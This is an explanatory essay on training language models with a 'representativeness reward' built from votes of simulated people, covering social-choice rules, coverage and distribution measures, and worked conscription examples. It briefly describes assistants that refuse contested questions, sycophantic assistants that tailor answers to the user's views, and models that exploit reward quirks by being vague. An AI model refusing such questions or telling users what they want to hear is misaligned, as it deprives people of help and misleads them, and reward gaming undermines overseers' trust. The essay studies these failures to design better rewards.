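# Representativeness rewards for language models that consult simulated populations

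## What is a representativeness reward, and what kind of model would need one?

A representativeness reward is a training score for how well a language model's answer reflects the views of a chosen group of people. Developers already train assistants on scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and this score would supplement them. It is mainly useful for contested questions, where people disagree because their values differ and there is no agreed correct answer. The clearest need for it is in a type of model that researchers proposed in 2026, which first asks simulated members of a population what they think about a contested question, then writes a reply based on their answers.

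*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with the question "Should we have mandatory national military service?" An ordinary assistant might set out arguments on both sides or lean gently towards one. Either way, the user would have trouble telling whose opinions shaped the reply, and Kraiczy and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting something different.

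### Following the question through

Simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE, replaces the single reply with a procedure. The model first chooses a target population, meaning the real people whose views the answer should reflect. For a question about national service, the user's country is a natural choice, but the proposal allows the user to choose a different population, such as people of conscription age.

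The model cannot ask those people, so it asks simulated people instead. These are language models, each given information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Kraiczy and colleagues' experiments show that such simulations can be simple to set up. One experiment simulated 310 participants in an online discussion of the 2024 American campus protests. The organisers had recruited them to match the US population, and the discussion ran on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. For each participant, the researchers gave an off-the-shelf model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a demographic profile (age, politics, religion, income and so on), the opinions the person had written, and the person's agree-or-disagree votes on others' opinions. They did no further training. The other experiment concerned personal advice on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum.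 It used HumanLM, a simulator that other researchers had trained to match the emotion and stance of users' real replies, and gave it a summary of each user's Reddit history.

If a simulated population has a thousand people, querying all of them about every question would be slow and expensive, and their replies would take up too much of the limited text a model can process at once. So a component called the router picks a few, perhaps ten, to query. Kraiczy and colleagues' router uses a lightweight predictor to estimate what position each simulated person would take on the question, then applies a selection rule that gives large like-minded groups their share of the places.

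Those chosen answer in their own words. On military service, some might mention the country's readiness to defend itself, and others what conscripts would have to give up. Their replies form the slate, which the model turns into one answer in the synthesis. The model also discloses whom it consulted, so that the user knows whose views the answer reflects.

In an earlier method called modular pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model consults several "community" language models on matters of value. The designers choose these models in advance, and Kraiczy and colleagues object that a fixed set cannot adapt to the full range of what users ask.

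### Why steering, and not error, is the worry

The motivation for this approach comes from *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli, Berker and colleagues, 2026), which concerns guidance on what people ought to do or think. Where such questions have no ground truth to check an answer against, a model's main failure cannot be incorrectness. Milli and colleagues see the main failure as reduced user agency, where the model steers people towards particular conclusions when it should help them form their own. They consider the prevailing approaches to alignment ill-suited to these questions, and want models to act as "faithful mirrors of society" rather than as arbiters.

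Although the question of whether to have military service has no answer key, a reply can still get relevant facts wrong, such as what service costs and what happened in countries that ended it. The statement "most people in this country oppose it" is also true or false. SAGE in effect replaces a question that has no answer key (should we?) with one that has a key at least in principle (what do these people think?). A representativeness reward would have nothing to measure without that replacement.

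Milli and colleagues want to protect the user's agency, but a representativeness reward would score how well an answer matches a population. An assistant could do a great deal for someone's agency by asking good questions about what that person values, without reporting anyone else's opinion. Agency can also be measured separately. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) rates assistants on six dimensions of support for human agency, using language models to simulate the user queries and evaluate the replies. A high representativeness score would therefore be evidence about agency only to the extent that Milli and colleagues are right about the connection between the two.

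Milli and colleagues' abstract on SAGE describes what a model does at inference time, while it is answering, and doesn't mention training or rewards. Kraiczy and colleagues concentrate on the router and leave the synthesis to future work. A representativeness reward for the answering model is therefore best understood as an addition to SAGE. Kraiczy and colleagues note that most work applying voting theory to AI alignment combines people's preferences before deployment, whereas their method combines them while the model is answering. The reward would bring the combining back into training, for a model that also continues to consult people after training.

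### Reinforcement learning from feedback

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text (tokens) and drawing one according to those probabilities, so it usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. A scoring procedure gives each sampled answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

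In one common variant, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose four answers about military service receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.5. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely, and leaves the third roughly as likely as before. Over many thousands of questions, writing habits that tend to score above average become more common.

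So do tricks that happen to beat the average, which is why developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a question, y an answer that π writes to it, r the reward and π₀ the model before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised, so a high β keeps π close to π₀. Lowering β allows larger gains in reward but raises the risk of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

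The scores can come from several sources. In the classic arrangement, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Increasingly, language models also make these comparisons.

The whole answer usually gets a single score. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a system that learns to lay out several perspectives on a question, even gives every token in an answer the same reward. This is a limitation for a model that works in stages, because you can't tell from a low score on the final answer about conscription whether the population was wrong, the router picked badly, or the writing distorted a good slate.

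### Helpfulness and harmlessness as targets

As a training target, helpfulness is meant to be how well an answer serves the person who asked, and harmlessness is meant to be how far it avoids content that could harm that person or anyone else. In practice, the judge's instructions and the training comparisons determine what these targets mean, and the instructions can lack detail. In the judge prompts that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) prints, the judge must say which of two responses to a user's input is "more helpful", with no definition of the term. The harmlessness prompt adds only that the judge should pick the response with less harmful content.

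Reward models trained for helpfulness score answers differently from those trained for harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares models trained only for one or the other, across two model families. The helpfulness-trained models did best on standard helpfulness tests. Unexpectedly, the harmlessness-trained models did better on tests designed to penalise answers that seem helpful but mislead or lack precision. They also did best overall on the harmlessness tests, except on tasks where an appropriate response should score higher than a refusal.

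That exception matters for contested questions. A refusal to discuss conscription is about as harmless as text gets, and it represents no one.

### Voters, alternatives and voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The voters are the people whose preferences count, and the alternatives (or candidates) are the things they choose among. Each voter casts a ballot, which may be a ranking of the alternatives, a rating for each, or the set the voter approves of. A voting rule turns the ballots into a single choice, ranking or score. In SAGE the alternatives are pieces of text. Kraiczy and colleagues, for instance, treat every simulated person's reply as a candidate for the slate. They count a voter as approving a reply once the voter's valuation of it reaches a threshold, which their rule gradually lowers.

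The same rankings can favour different answers depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose nine simulated people rank three draft answers on military service. Draft A argues for it, draft C argues against it, and draft B reports both views and how many people hold each. Four people rank the drafts A, B, C; three rank them C, B, A; and two rank them B, C, A. A rule that counts first places picks A, which has four. A rule that compares the drafts in pairs picks B, because five people prefer B to A and six prefer B to C. The first rule would therefore train the model towards advocacy, and the second towards reporting.

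This is enough vocabulary for a more exact definition of the reward. Kraiczy and colleagues give each person i a function rᵢ(p, o), the value that person i places on response o to prompt p. They call this a reward function, but it describes one person's preferences and is not yet a training score. A representativeness reward would combine the individual values into one number:

R(p, o) = F(r₁(p, o), r₂(p, o), …, rₙ(p, o))

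F is the voting rule, and a plain average is one of many options. Some rules use rankings, so they need several alternatives at once. Reinforcement learning already supplies these, because the model samples several drafts for each question. The drafts can serve as the candidates, and F then returns each draft's standing relative to the others.

Nobody has rᵢ for millions of real people, so the estimates have to come from simulated people. Any fidelity gap, the difference between what a simulated person says and what the real one would endorse, carries over into R. Kraiczy and colleagues also lacked human valuations, so they tested how well their slates represented the simulated population, which is a weaker claim than saying the slates represent the real people being simulated.

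### Which steps the reward could train

The synthesis is the clearest case, because the model can misrepresent the ten replies when it combines them into one answer. It might drop a minority's main reason, present a lopsided slate as an even split, or let its own leaning bias the summary. A vote by simulated people on the finished answer would detect at least some of these faults. It seems important that the voters include simulated people whom the router did not query, because if only the ten on the slate vote, the reward cannot detect a group that the router missed.

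During training, unlike in live answering, a developer has time to query all thousand simulated people on a practice question and check how well ten of them represent the rest. Kraiczy and colleagues make this comparison offline. They train their predictor on the simulated people's actual replies and select people using a rule with proven guarantees. On both of their datasets, the result met their standard of proportional representation more often than random selection did. So a router can work tolerably well without a reinforcement reward. A reward might still improve it, particularly if a slate's quality depends on how the model will later use it.

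Choosing the population is harder. If the model is rewarded for representing whichever population it picks, an easy way to score well is to pick people who agree with each other. Retired generals, for example, might be easier to represent on conscription than a whole country. Something other than this reward therefore has to determine the population: the user, a rule the developer sets, or a separate judgement of whether the choice suits the question.

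Disclosure is another kind of task, because voters can like an answer that misreports whom the model consulted. There is a record of who was queried, so an ordinary accuracy check would be enough to catch such misreports. Milli and colleagues also want the model to disclose how representative its synthesis is. A developer could train this by comparing the model's stated figure with the score that the simulated population later gives. Kraiczy and colleagues include confidence estimation among the components that a trustworthy version of SAGE still needs, along with high-fidelity simulation and suitable user interfaces.

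### Why a helpfulness score would not be enough

A good helpfulness score might do some of the work of a representativeness reward, since an answer that reflects the range of opinion on conscription is more helpful than one that hides it. But suppose two replies differ in a single sentence, where one says that the country is evenly divided and the other that seven in ten people are opposed. A judge working from the prompts in *Probing Preference Representations* is given only the question and the two replies, so it has no basis for preferring the accurate one unless it happens to have learned the polling results.

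If the model can write a fluent, balanced-sounding answer without querying anyone, and the judge scores it as highly as an answer built from a real slate, the training update won't encourage the model to consult simulated people or use what they said. Any penalty for delay would discourage consulting.

Helpfulness scores may also tilt answers towards the person asking. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants trained on human feedback learn to agree with the user, validate the user and keep friction low. Asked about conscription, such an assistant would give an enthusiast one answer and a pacifist another, even in the same country with the same distribution of opinion. This tendency is difficult to detect on such questions. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, point out that earlier work measured sycophancy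 only as agreement with a user's explicitly stated beliefs, which researchers could compare with a ground truth. They add a broader category, social sycophancy, which means taking excessive care to preserve the image users want to have of themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument is also partly a challenge to SAGE, because they regard combining people's preferences as incomplete on its own and would presumably find a representativeness reward insufficient too.

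*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses a score of this general type, from a judge that predicts user satisfaction, and regresses the judge's rewards on features of the responses. Cautious phrases such as "before making" and plain refusals lowered the reward in every environment. In two settings where users sought advice, referring the user to a professional also lowered it, while asking the user a question raised it. In another setting, contrastive words such as "however" raised it. These coefficients describe only the responses that the study's models happened to write, as the paper cautions, and satisfaction is narrower than helpfulness.

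The most interesting result here is the one for "however". A reward for contrast might nudge a model into mentioning the other side, but the word is easy to add and doesn't indicate how many people hold the view that follows it.

All this evidence is indirect, since it comes from ordinary assistants and judges. A direct test would train a SAGE model on helpfulness alone and then ask members of the target population whether its answers reflect their views. Until someone runs that test, the strongest argument for a separate reward is that a judge without access to a population's views cannot reliably score how well an answer reflects them.

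As of October 2026, no published system appears to be trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and representativeness together, although this literature is growing so fast that one could easily go unnoticed. The most similar system is probably the one in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. After a supervised stage that teaches the model a two-part output format, it samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer on the sum of three components: how fully it covers a reference set of human perspectives, how distinct its perspectives are, and how consistently it keeps to the format. The sum has no separate term for helpfulness or harmlessness. The coverage component compares each answer with the reference set, without anyone voting on it.

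## What makes an answer representative?

"Representative" can mean at least five things. An answer might state the majority's view or say something most people can accept. It might cover every reasonable view, match the shares of people who hold each view, or give each group its due share of the answer. A developer has to choose among these meanings because they can favour different answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever the reward measures.

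Suppose that 100 simulated people stand in for a country, and the question is again whether to have mandatory military service. Sixty oppose it, 30 favour it, and 10 want compulsory civilian service instead, such as a year's work in a hospital. The model drafts four answers:

- W argues only against military service.
- X gives equal space to the cases for and against, and leaves out civilian service.
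- Y presents all three views, with space in proportion to the number of people who hold each.
- Z says only that people disagree.

### The majority's view, or one that most people accept

The simplest test is whether an answer takes the most common position. W passes. X, Y and Z fail because they take no side, although Y shows that opponents are the largest group. The test doesn't account for the size of the majority, so W would pass whether 51 or 95 people opposed service.

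If the goal is a statement that most people can accept, the natural measure is the share of the population that would accept it. The 60/30/10 split isn't enough to determine that share, because acceptance also depends on how people feel about views they don't hold. The 60 opponents and few others might accept W. All 100 might accept Z, because it is true and commits nobody to anything. Many might also accept a compromise, such as voluntary service with a civilian option, even though none of the 100 proposed it.

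Researchers have trained models towards this kind of agreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues in which a reward model predicts individual approval and guides training towards statements with high consensus. But in their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Wu and Bodhwani caution that producing one broadly acceptable response is different from representing the range of people's preferences and how common each one is. Z is an extreme case of that difference.

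### Covering every reasonable view

The usual vocabulary for range and prevalence comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term they borrow from political science. A model has Overton pluralism if its response contains the whole window, and a single reply can manage this by combining the views. (They also define steerable pluralism, the ability to answer faithfully from one specified perspective, which is closer to what a single simulated person has to do.)

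Coverage measures this directly:

coverage = reasonable views that the answer represents ÷ all reasonable views

On the military service question, W covers one view of three, X two, Y all three and Z none. Population-weighted coverage is the share of people whose views the answer covers, which is 0.6 for W, 0.9 for X, 1.0 for Y and 0 for Z. Weighting reduces the penalty for leaving out a rare view. X loses a third of the unweighted coverage by omitting civilian service, but only a tenth of the weighted coverage.

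In these figures, a group counts as covered if the answer gives its view any space, which favors Y. In a 200-word answer, civilian service would get 20 words, about one sentence, and its ten supporters might reasonably find that too little.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the assumption by asking people whether they feel represented. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three questions from a set of 60, 15 political and 45 about everyday values. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how fully replies from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A reply counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average. The groups seem to reflect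 real differences, since people approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

Coverage was low. Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. The weighted average was 0.48. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise coverage to only 0.69, or 0.77 weighted.

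An answer like W that fully satisfied the largest group on every question, and nobody else, would have a weighted score of 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.53. The models' scores may be low partly because the largest group is hard to satisfy, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it. But a reward for weighted coverage would encourage a model to satisfy the largest group first.

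Unweighted coverage has a different weakness, which is that it counts every viewpoint equally, however few people hold it. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, for a coverage of 0.44, but those four were held by under 7% of participants. With about 60 people answering each question, that is roughly four people, one per viewpoint. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of them. It is hard to believe that R1's answer was the more representative of the two, and I expect a reward based on unweighted coverage would push models toward eccentric opinions.

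Surveys on this scale are too expensive to repeat during training, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, each comparison used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. With Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as predictors, the paper's method gave correlations of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.19, which also call for caution because they mix predicted and human ratings. The study included no models from 2026.

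Coverage also depends on how finely someone divides opinion into views. If 40 of the 60 opponents object on grounds of liberty and 20 on grounds of cost, a version of W that mentions only liberty has a weighted coverage of 0.4, rather than the 0.6 it gets when all opponents are counted as holding one view. Automating the division is difficult. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Kialo debates and Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point to the other side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) avoids counting viewpoints by having a model label each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". X and Y would each be labelled "both", so the label would not show that X omits civilian service.

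A model can also raise its coverage by listing as many positions as it can. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the fraction of the answer's views that people support. If Y added three positions that nobody holds, its coverage would stay at 1.0 and its validity would fall to 0.5.

The wording of the user's question also affects how representative the answer is. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) breaks real crowd responses into separate claims and checks how many a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. A model that writes Y for a neutral user might therefore write something closer to W for a declared pacifist, and a benchmark of only neutral questions would miss the difference.

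### Matching the shares of opinion

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as the target population is. Total variation distance measures how far it falls short:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all views of |P(view) − Q(view)|

P holds the population's shares and Q the model's. The result is the fraction of the model's output that would have to move from one view to another to match the population. W gives all its share to opposition, so its gaps are 40, 30 and 10 points, and its distance is half their sum, or 40 points. X has gaps of 10, 20 and 10 points, so its distance is 20. Y's distance is 0, and Z's is undefined because it gives no view any share.

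Applying the formula to a single answer goes beyond the original definition, which concerns the responses a model gives when sampled repeatedly. A model could argue against service in 60% of its replies, for it in 30% and for civilian service in 10%, and match the population perfectly while giving every user a one-sided answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to sampling for this reason and favours a single response that brings the positions together. SAGE writes one answer from a slate, so the shares within that answer are more useful than the shares across repeated samples.

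Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, used total variation distance to test how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, drawn from 20 datasets. Their score compares a model's distance with that of a uniform guess, which spreads its prediction evenly over the options:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ uniform guess's distance)

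A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the military service question, a uniform guess is about 27 points from the true shares, so this formula gives Y 100, X 25 and W −50. For stability, the benchmark instead divides by an average over each dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

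The more durable finding may be that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where opinion was divided. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, likewise found that current instruction tuning reduces distributional alignment, though he presents a training method that improves both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary training will produce something like Y on contested questions.

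Simulating several kinds of people may make a model's answers more representative. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that generates perspectives for different demographic personas and combines the resulting predictions, without training on observed opinion data. The paper evaluated the method on two sets of questions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. Across four open models, the divergence was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with modular pluralism, which uses a fixed set of community models. These are relative improvements, so they don't show that the predictions were close to the true shares.

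An answer can also be close to the population's shares and still have a serious omission. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which a prediction is only 10 points from the true shares but assigns nothing to a view that one person in ten holds. Here, an answer split 65/35/0 and one split 50/40/10 are both 10 points from the population, but only the second mentions civilian service.

Errors can also cancel out between groups. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose the same option, and a model swaps the two percentages. Its overall distance is zero, even though it is off by 60 points for each group. Similarly, an answer about conscription could report the national split correctly but attribute young people's view to the old.

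Small differences in distance may be meaningless. If the 100 simulated people are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is about five percentage points on the 60% share and three on the 10% share, so a reward that distinguishes a distance of 2 from a distance of 4 is probably rewarding sampling noise.

### A share for each group

Proportional representation means that each group of people gets about its share of the places. On a slate of ten replies, the 60 opponents would get six places, the 30 supporters three, and the ten who want civilian service one. On a slate of five, that last group's share is half a place, so whether it gets a place depends on the exact rule.

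In this example, proportional representation looks the same as matching the shares, but the two can differ because one reply may satisfy people from more than one group. Suppose a simulated person says that everyone owes the country a year of service, either military or civilian. Some supporters of military service might approve of that reply, and so might the people who want civilian service. A proportional rule can count everyone who approves, while a distributional measure has to assign the reply to one view or add a new category for it.

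An informal test of a finished answer is whether every group gets at least its share of the space. Only Y passes. However, counting the people in groups that fall short gives an odd result of 40 for W and 70 for X. X leaves out the ten who want civilian service and gives the 60 opponents only half the space. The opponents lose very little, but a head count treats them the same as people whose view is missing altogether.

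### Why the measures conflict

The table leaves out the share of people who would accept each answer, since that requires ratings as well as positions.

| Answer | Takes the majority's side | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Distance from true shares | Every group gets its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Yes | 0.33 | 0.6 | 40 points | No |
| X | No | 0.67 | 0.9 | 20 points | No |
| Y | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 points | Yes |
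| Z | No | 0 | 0 | Undefined | No |

Y does very well here, but a model in training won't always produce a Y, so the choice of measure matters when the reward is used to rank imperfect drafts. Suppose one draft gives all three views equal space and another splits its space 65/35/0. The first has full coverage but is 27 points from the true shares. The second has a weighted coverage of 0.9 and is 10 points away. The first draft would score higher under a reward for coverage, and the second would score higher under a reward for matching shares.

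The disagreement arises because coverage only measures whether a view is present, so giving more space to an adequately represented view does not change it. Total variation distance penalises too much space as well as too little, but it penalises dropping a ten-point view no more than taking ten points from a 60-point view.

A training algorithm needs a number for every draft, but Z's distance is undefined. If the developer's code records this as zero, Z ties with Y and the model can learn to be vague. Assigning Z the largest possible distance would avoid this.

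### Opinion splits and advice

Share-matching makes most sense when the user wants to know what people think. If someone asks how the country is divided on conscription, the answer is 60/30/10, and giving the two sides equal space in X could suggest that they are equally popular. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance in Overton pluralism and suggest stating how much support each view has.

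Advice is different, because an option's popularity is only weak evidence that it suits the person asking. One of the questions that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used comes from someone who lent a friend £100, hasn't had it back after two months, and wants a tactful way to raise it. If 60 people in 100 would send a friendly reminder, 30 would wait and ten would write the money off, dividing the reply 60/30/10 would be a strange way to help. The rarest suggestion might be the best one for this friendship. Useful advice would explain when each option makes sense and give each explanation as much space as it needs.

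Sorensen and colleagues identify two further problems with matching shares. A model that follows the population will give common views more often even when they are harmful, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each response. Wu and Bodhwani add that a tool for deliberation may emphasise neglected arguments on purpose, which they consider defensible as long as the developer says whether the system is estimating public opinion or transforming it.

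A developer could also score an answer's stated shares for accuracy and its discussion for coverage, without requiring the space given to each view to match its share. An answer might spend a full paragraph on civilian service, because the idea is unfamiliar, and say plainly that ten people in 100 support it. Its stated shares would be exact even though its word count was far from proportional. For most contested questions, this seems a better target than Y's strict allocation of space.

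### Accurate answers that nobody likes

An answer can report opinion correctly and still please no one. Opponents of conscription may dislike how much of Y goes to the other side. Supporters may resent being told that they are a minority, and the people who want civilian service may find their one sentence insulting. Y's distance from the true shares is still zero, because that distance depends on how many people hold each view, not on how they feel about the answer.

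*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measures these qualities separately. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, and five models wrote 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it seemed for making policy. Because the ratings were separate, a supporter of conscription could say that a summary captured her view perfectly but was a poor basis for a decision. The researchers then tested 18 models as summarisers and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views.

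Coverage may also differ from perceived neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models' replies. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison involved only seven models and 15 questions, so this correlation could easily be due to chance. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, because a bland reply like Z can seem neutral while representing nobody.

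A reward that combines people's ratings of an answer will measure accuracy only if those people value accuracy and can recognise it. If a developer wants the split of opinion it states to be correct, checking the figures against the simulated population's positions is safer than relying on the ratings.

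## How can simulated votes be turned into a reward?

The procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning with a panel of simulated people in place of the usual judge. For each practice question, the developer's code

1. samples several answers from the model, say eight;
2. asks each simulated person on the panel to rate the answers, rank them, or say which ones are acceptable;
3. applies a voting rule to these ballots;
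4. turns the result into one number per answer;
5. updates the model so that answers scoring above the average for their question become more likely.

The wording of the ballot partly determines the outcome, because a voter may dislike an answer she considers accurate. Suppose voters rate how well each answer represents their own view, on a scale up to ten, and everyone in a group gives the same ratings. Real people's ratings would vary, but uniform groups keep the arithmetic short. W is again the one-sided answer, X the two-sided one, Y the proportional one and Z the empty one.

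| Voters | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 opponents of military service | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 supporters | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 who want civilian service | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

### A number for every answer

Many voting rules produce only a winner. That is enough for choosing an answer at response time, as in Freedman's 2026 proposal, which Kraiczy and colleagues describe as generating diverse candidate answers and then holding a vote to select one. Training also needs a reward that distinguishes between the losing drafts. If the winner gets 1 and the other three drafts get 0, the average is 0.25 and the update discourages all three losers equally. If W wins, Y and Z receive the same penalty, even though all 100 people prefer Y to Z.

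One way to score every draft is to use the tally that decides the winner. Under plurality, a draft's score can be its share of first-place votes. A Condorcet winner beats every other draft in head-to-head contests, and the Copeland score extends this idea by counting how many contests each draft wins. W beats each of the other three drafts by 60 votes to 40, so its Copeland score is 3.

The Borda rule uses each voter's whole ranking. With four drafts, each voter gives three points to their favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. X gets 60 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 220 points. Dividing a draft's points by the maximum, here 300, gives its pairwise win rate, which is the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random one of the other drafts. X's win rate is 0.73.

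Ratings allow a third approach, the welfare function, which combines each person's satisfaction into one score. The mean rating is the utilitarian version. Nash welfare multiplies the ratings, or equivalently takes their geometric mean, so a very low rating lowers the score more than a very high one raises it. The most egalitarian version scores an answer by the rating of the least satisfied group.

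| Score | W | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places (plurality) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | W |
| Head-to-head contests won (Copeland) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | W |
| Pairwise win rate (Borda) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.17 | X |
| Mean rating | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | X |
| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 3.98 | 6.43 | 6.47 | 5.00 | Y |
| Lowest group rating | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Y |
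| Share rating it 5 or above (approval) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Y and Z |

The rules that favour W let the 60 opponents outvote everyone else. X does well when the rule counts second places, because most people find it tolerable. Y does best when the rule gives extra weight to the worst off, because ten people rate X at 2.

Some of these margins are small. If the opponents gave X a 6, its mean would fall to 6.2 and Y would lead. If the ten people who want civilian service gave X a 3, X would overtake Y on Nash welfare. Approval is even more sensitive, because the developer's choice of threshold can decide the winner. At a threshold of 5, the empty answer Z ties with Y, because approval doesn't count how far a rating is above the threshold. Y leads alone at 6, X at 7 and W at 8.

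Nash welfare multiplies the voters' ratings, so a single zero makes the product zero. One voter could therefore veto an answer that everyone else loves. Starting the rating scale at 1 avoids this.

### What the update does with the scores

The winner matters less here than in an election, because the update makes every draft that scores above average more likely. The four mean ratings average 6.2, so the update reinforces W, X and Y and makes only Z less likely. Training on the mean would still favour X most, but it would also reinforce one-sided answers like W as long as the model keeps producing vague ones.

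The lowest group ratings average 3.5. This score rightly encourages Y, but it also encourages Z and discourages X, which 90 people rate at 7 or above. Early in training, the model may not be able to write anything like Y. Z's lowest group rating is the highest of the remaining three, so the model could learn to say nothing before it learns to say anything useful. Nash welfare does better in this example because it encourages X and Y and discourages W and Z.

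The size of the gaps matters too. For the objective described earlier (average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model π₀), the ideal solution has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues use this formula in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) to warn that training can magnify small errors in combining preferences. Suppose the starting model writes W, X, Y and Z equally often, and the reward is the mean rating, which is only 0.3 points out of ten higher for X than for Y. With β at 1, the trained model would write X 39% of the time, Y 29%, W 26% and Z 6%. With β at 0.1, it would write X 94% of the time and Y 5%.

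Using average Borda points per voter instead of win rates (2.2 instead of 0.73 for X) triples every gap in this example without changing the order, which has the same effect as cutting β to a third. Some training algorithms avoid this dependence on scale by dividing each question's scores by their standard deviation, but when all the drafts are about equally good, the division inflates trivial differences between them.

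### The voting rule inside an ordinary reward model

A developer who trains a reward model in the standard way is already using a voting rule, probably without having chosen it. The usual method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that each answer has a score r and that

probability that a voter prefers a to b = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training fits the scores to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible. The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if people disagree because their values differ, the resulting scores still rank the answers, but by Borda count.

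At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating each opponent, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on scoring tournaments. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, drawn evenly across pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

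On the example votes, a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would therefore put X first, and the language model would learn to present two sides. But Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. This changes the hidden rule to Copeland, so the reward model would put W first and the language model would learn to argue one side.

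Another weakness of win rates is that they depend on the other answers in the batch. Suppose the model samples a paraphrase of Z alongside the original four answers. Everyone prefers Y to both versions of Z, so Y's win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.63 and passes W's, which stays at 0.60, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models frequently produce near-copies, so this could happen often.

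Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues (2025), which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. If Z and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, Y goes back to 0.50. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and a poor measure might treat "most people oppose it" and "most people support it" as near-copies. Mean ratings and Nash welfare don't need this correction, because a draft's rating doesn't have to depend on the other drafts.

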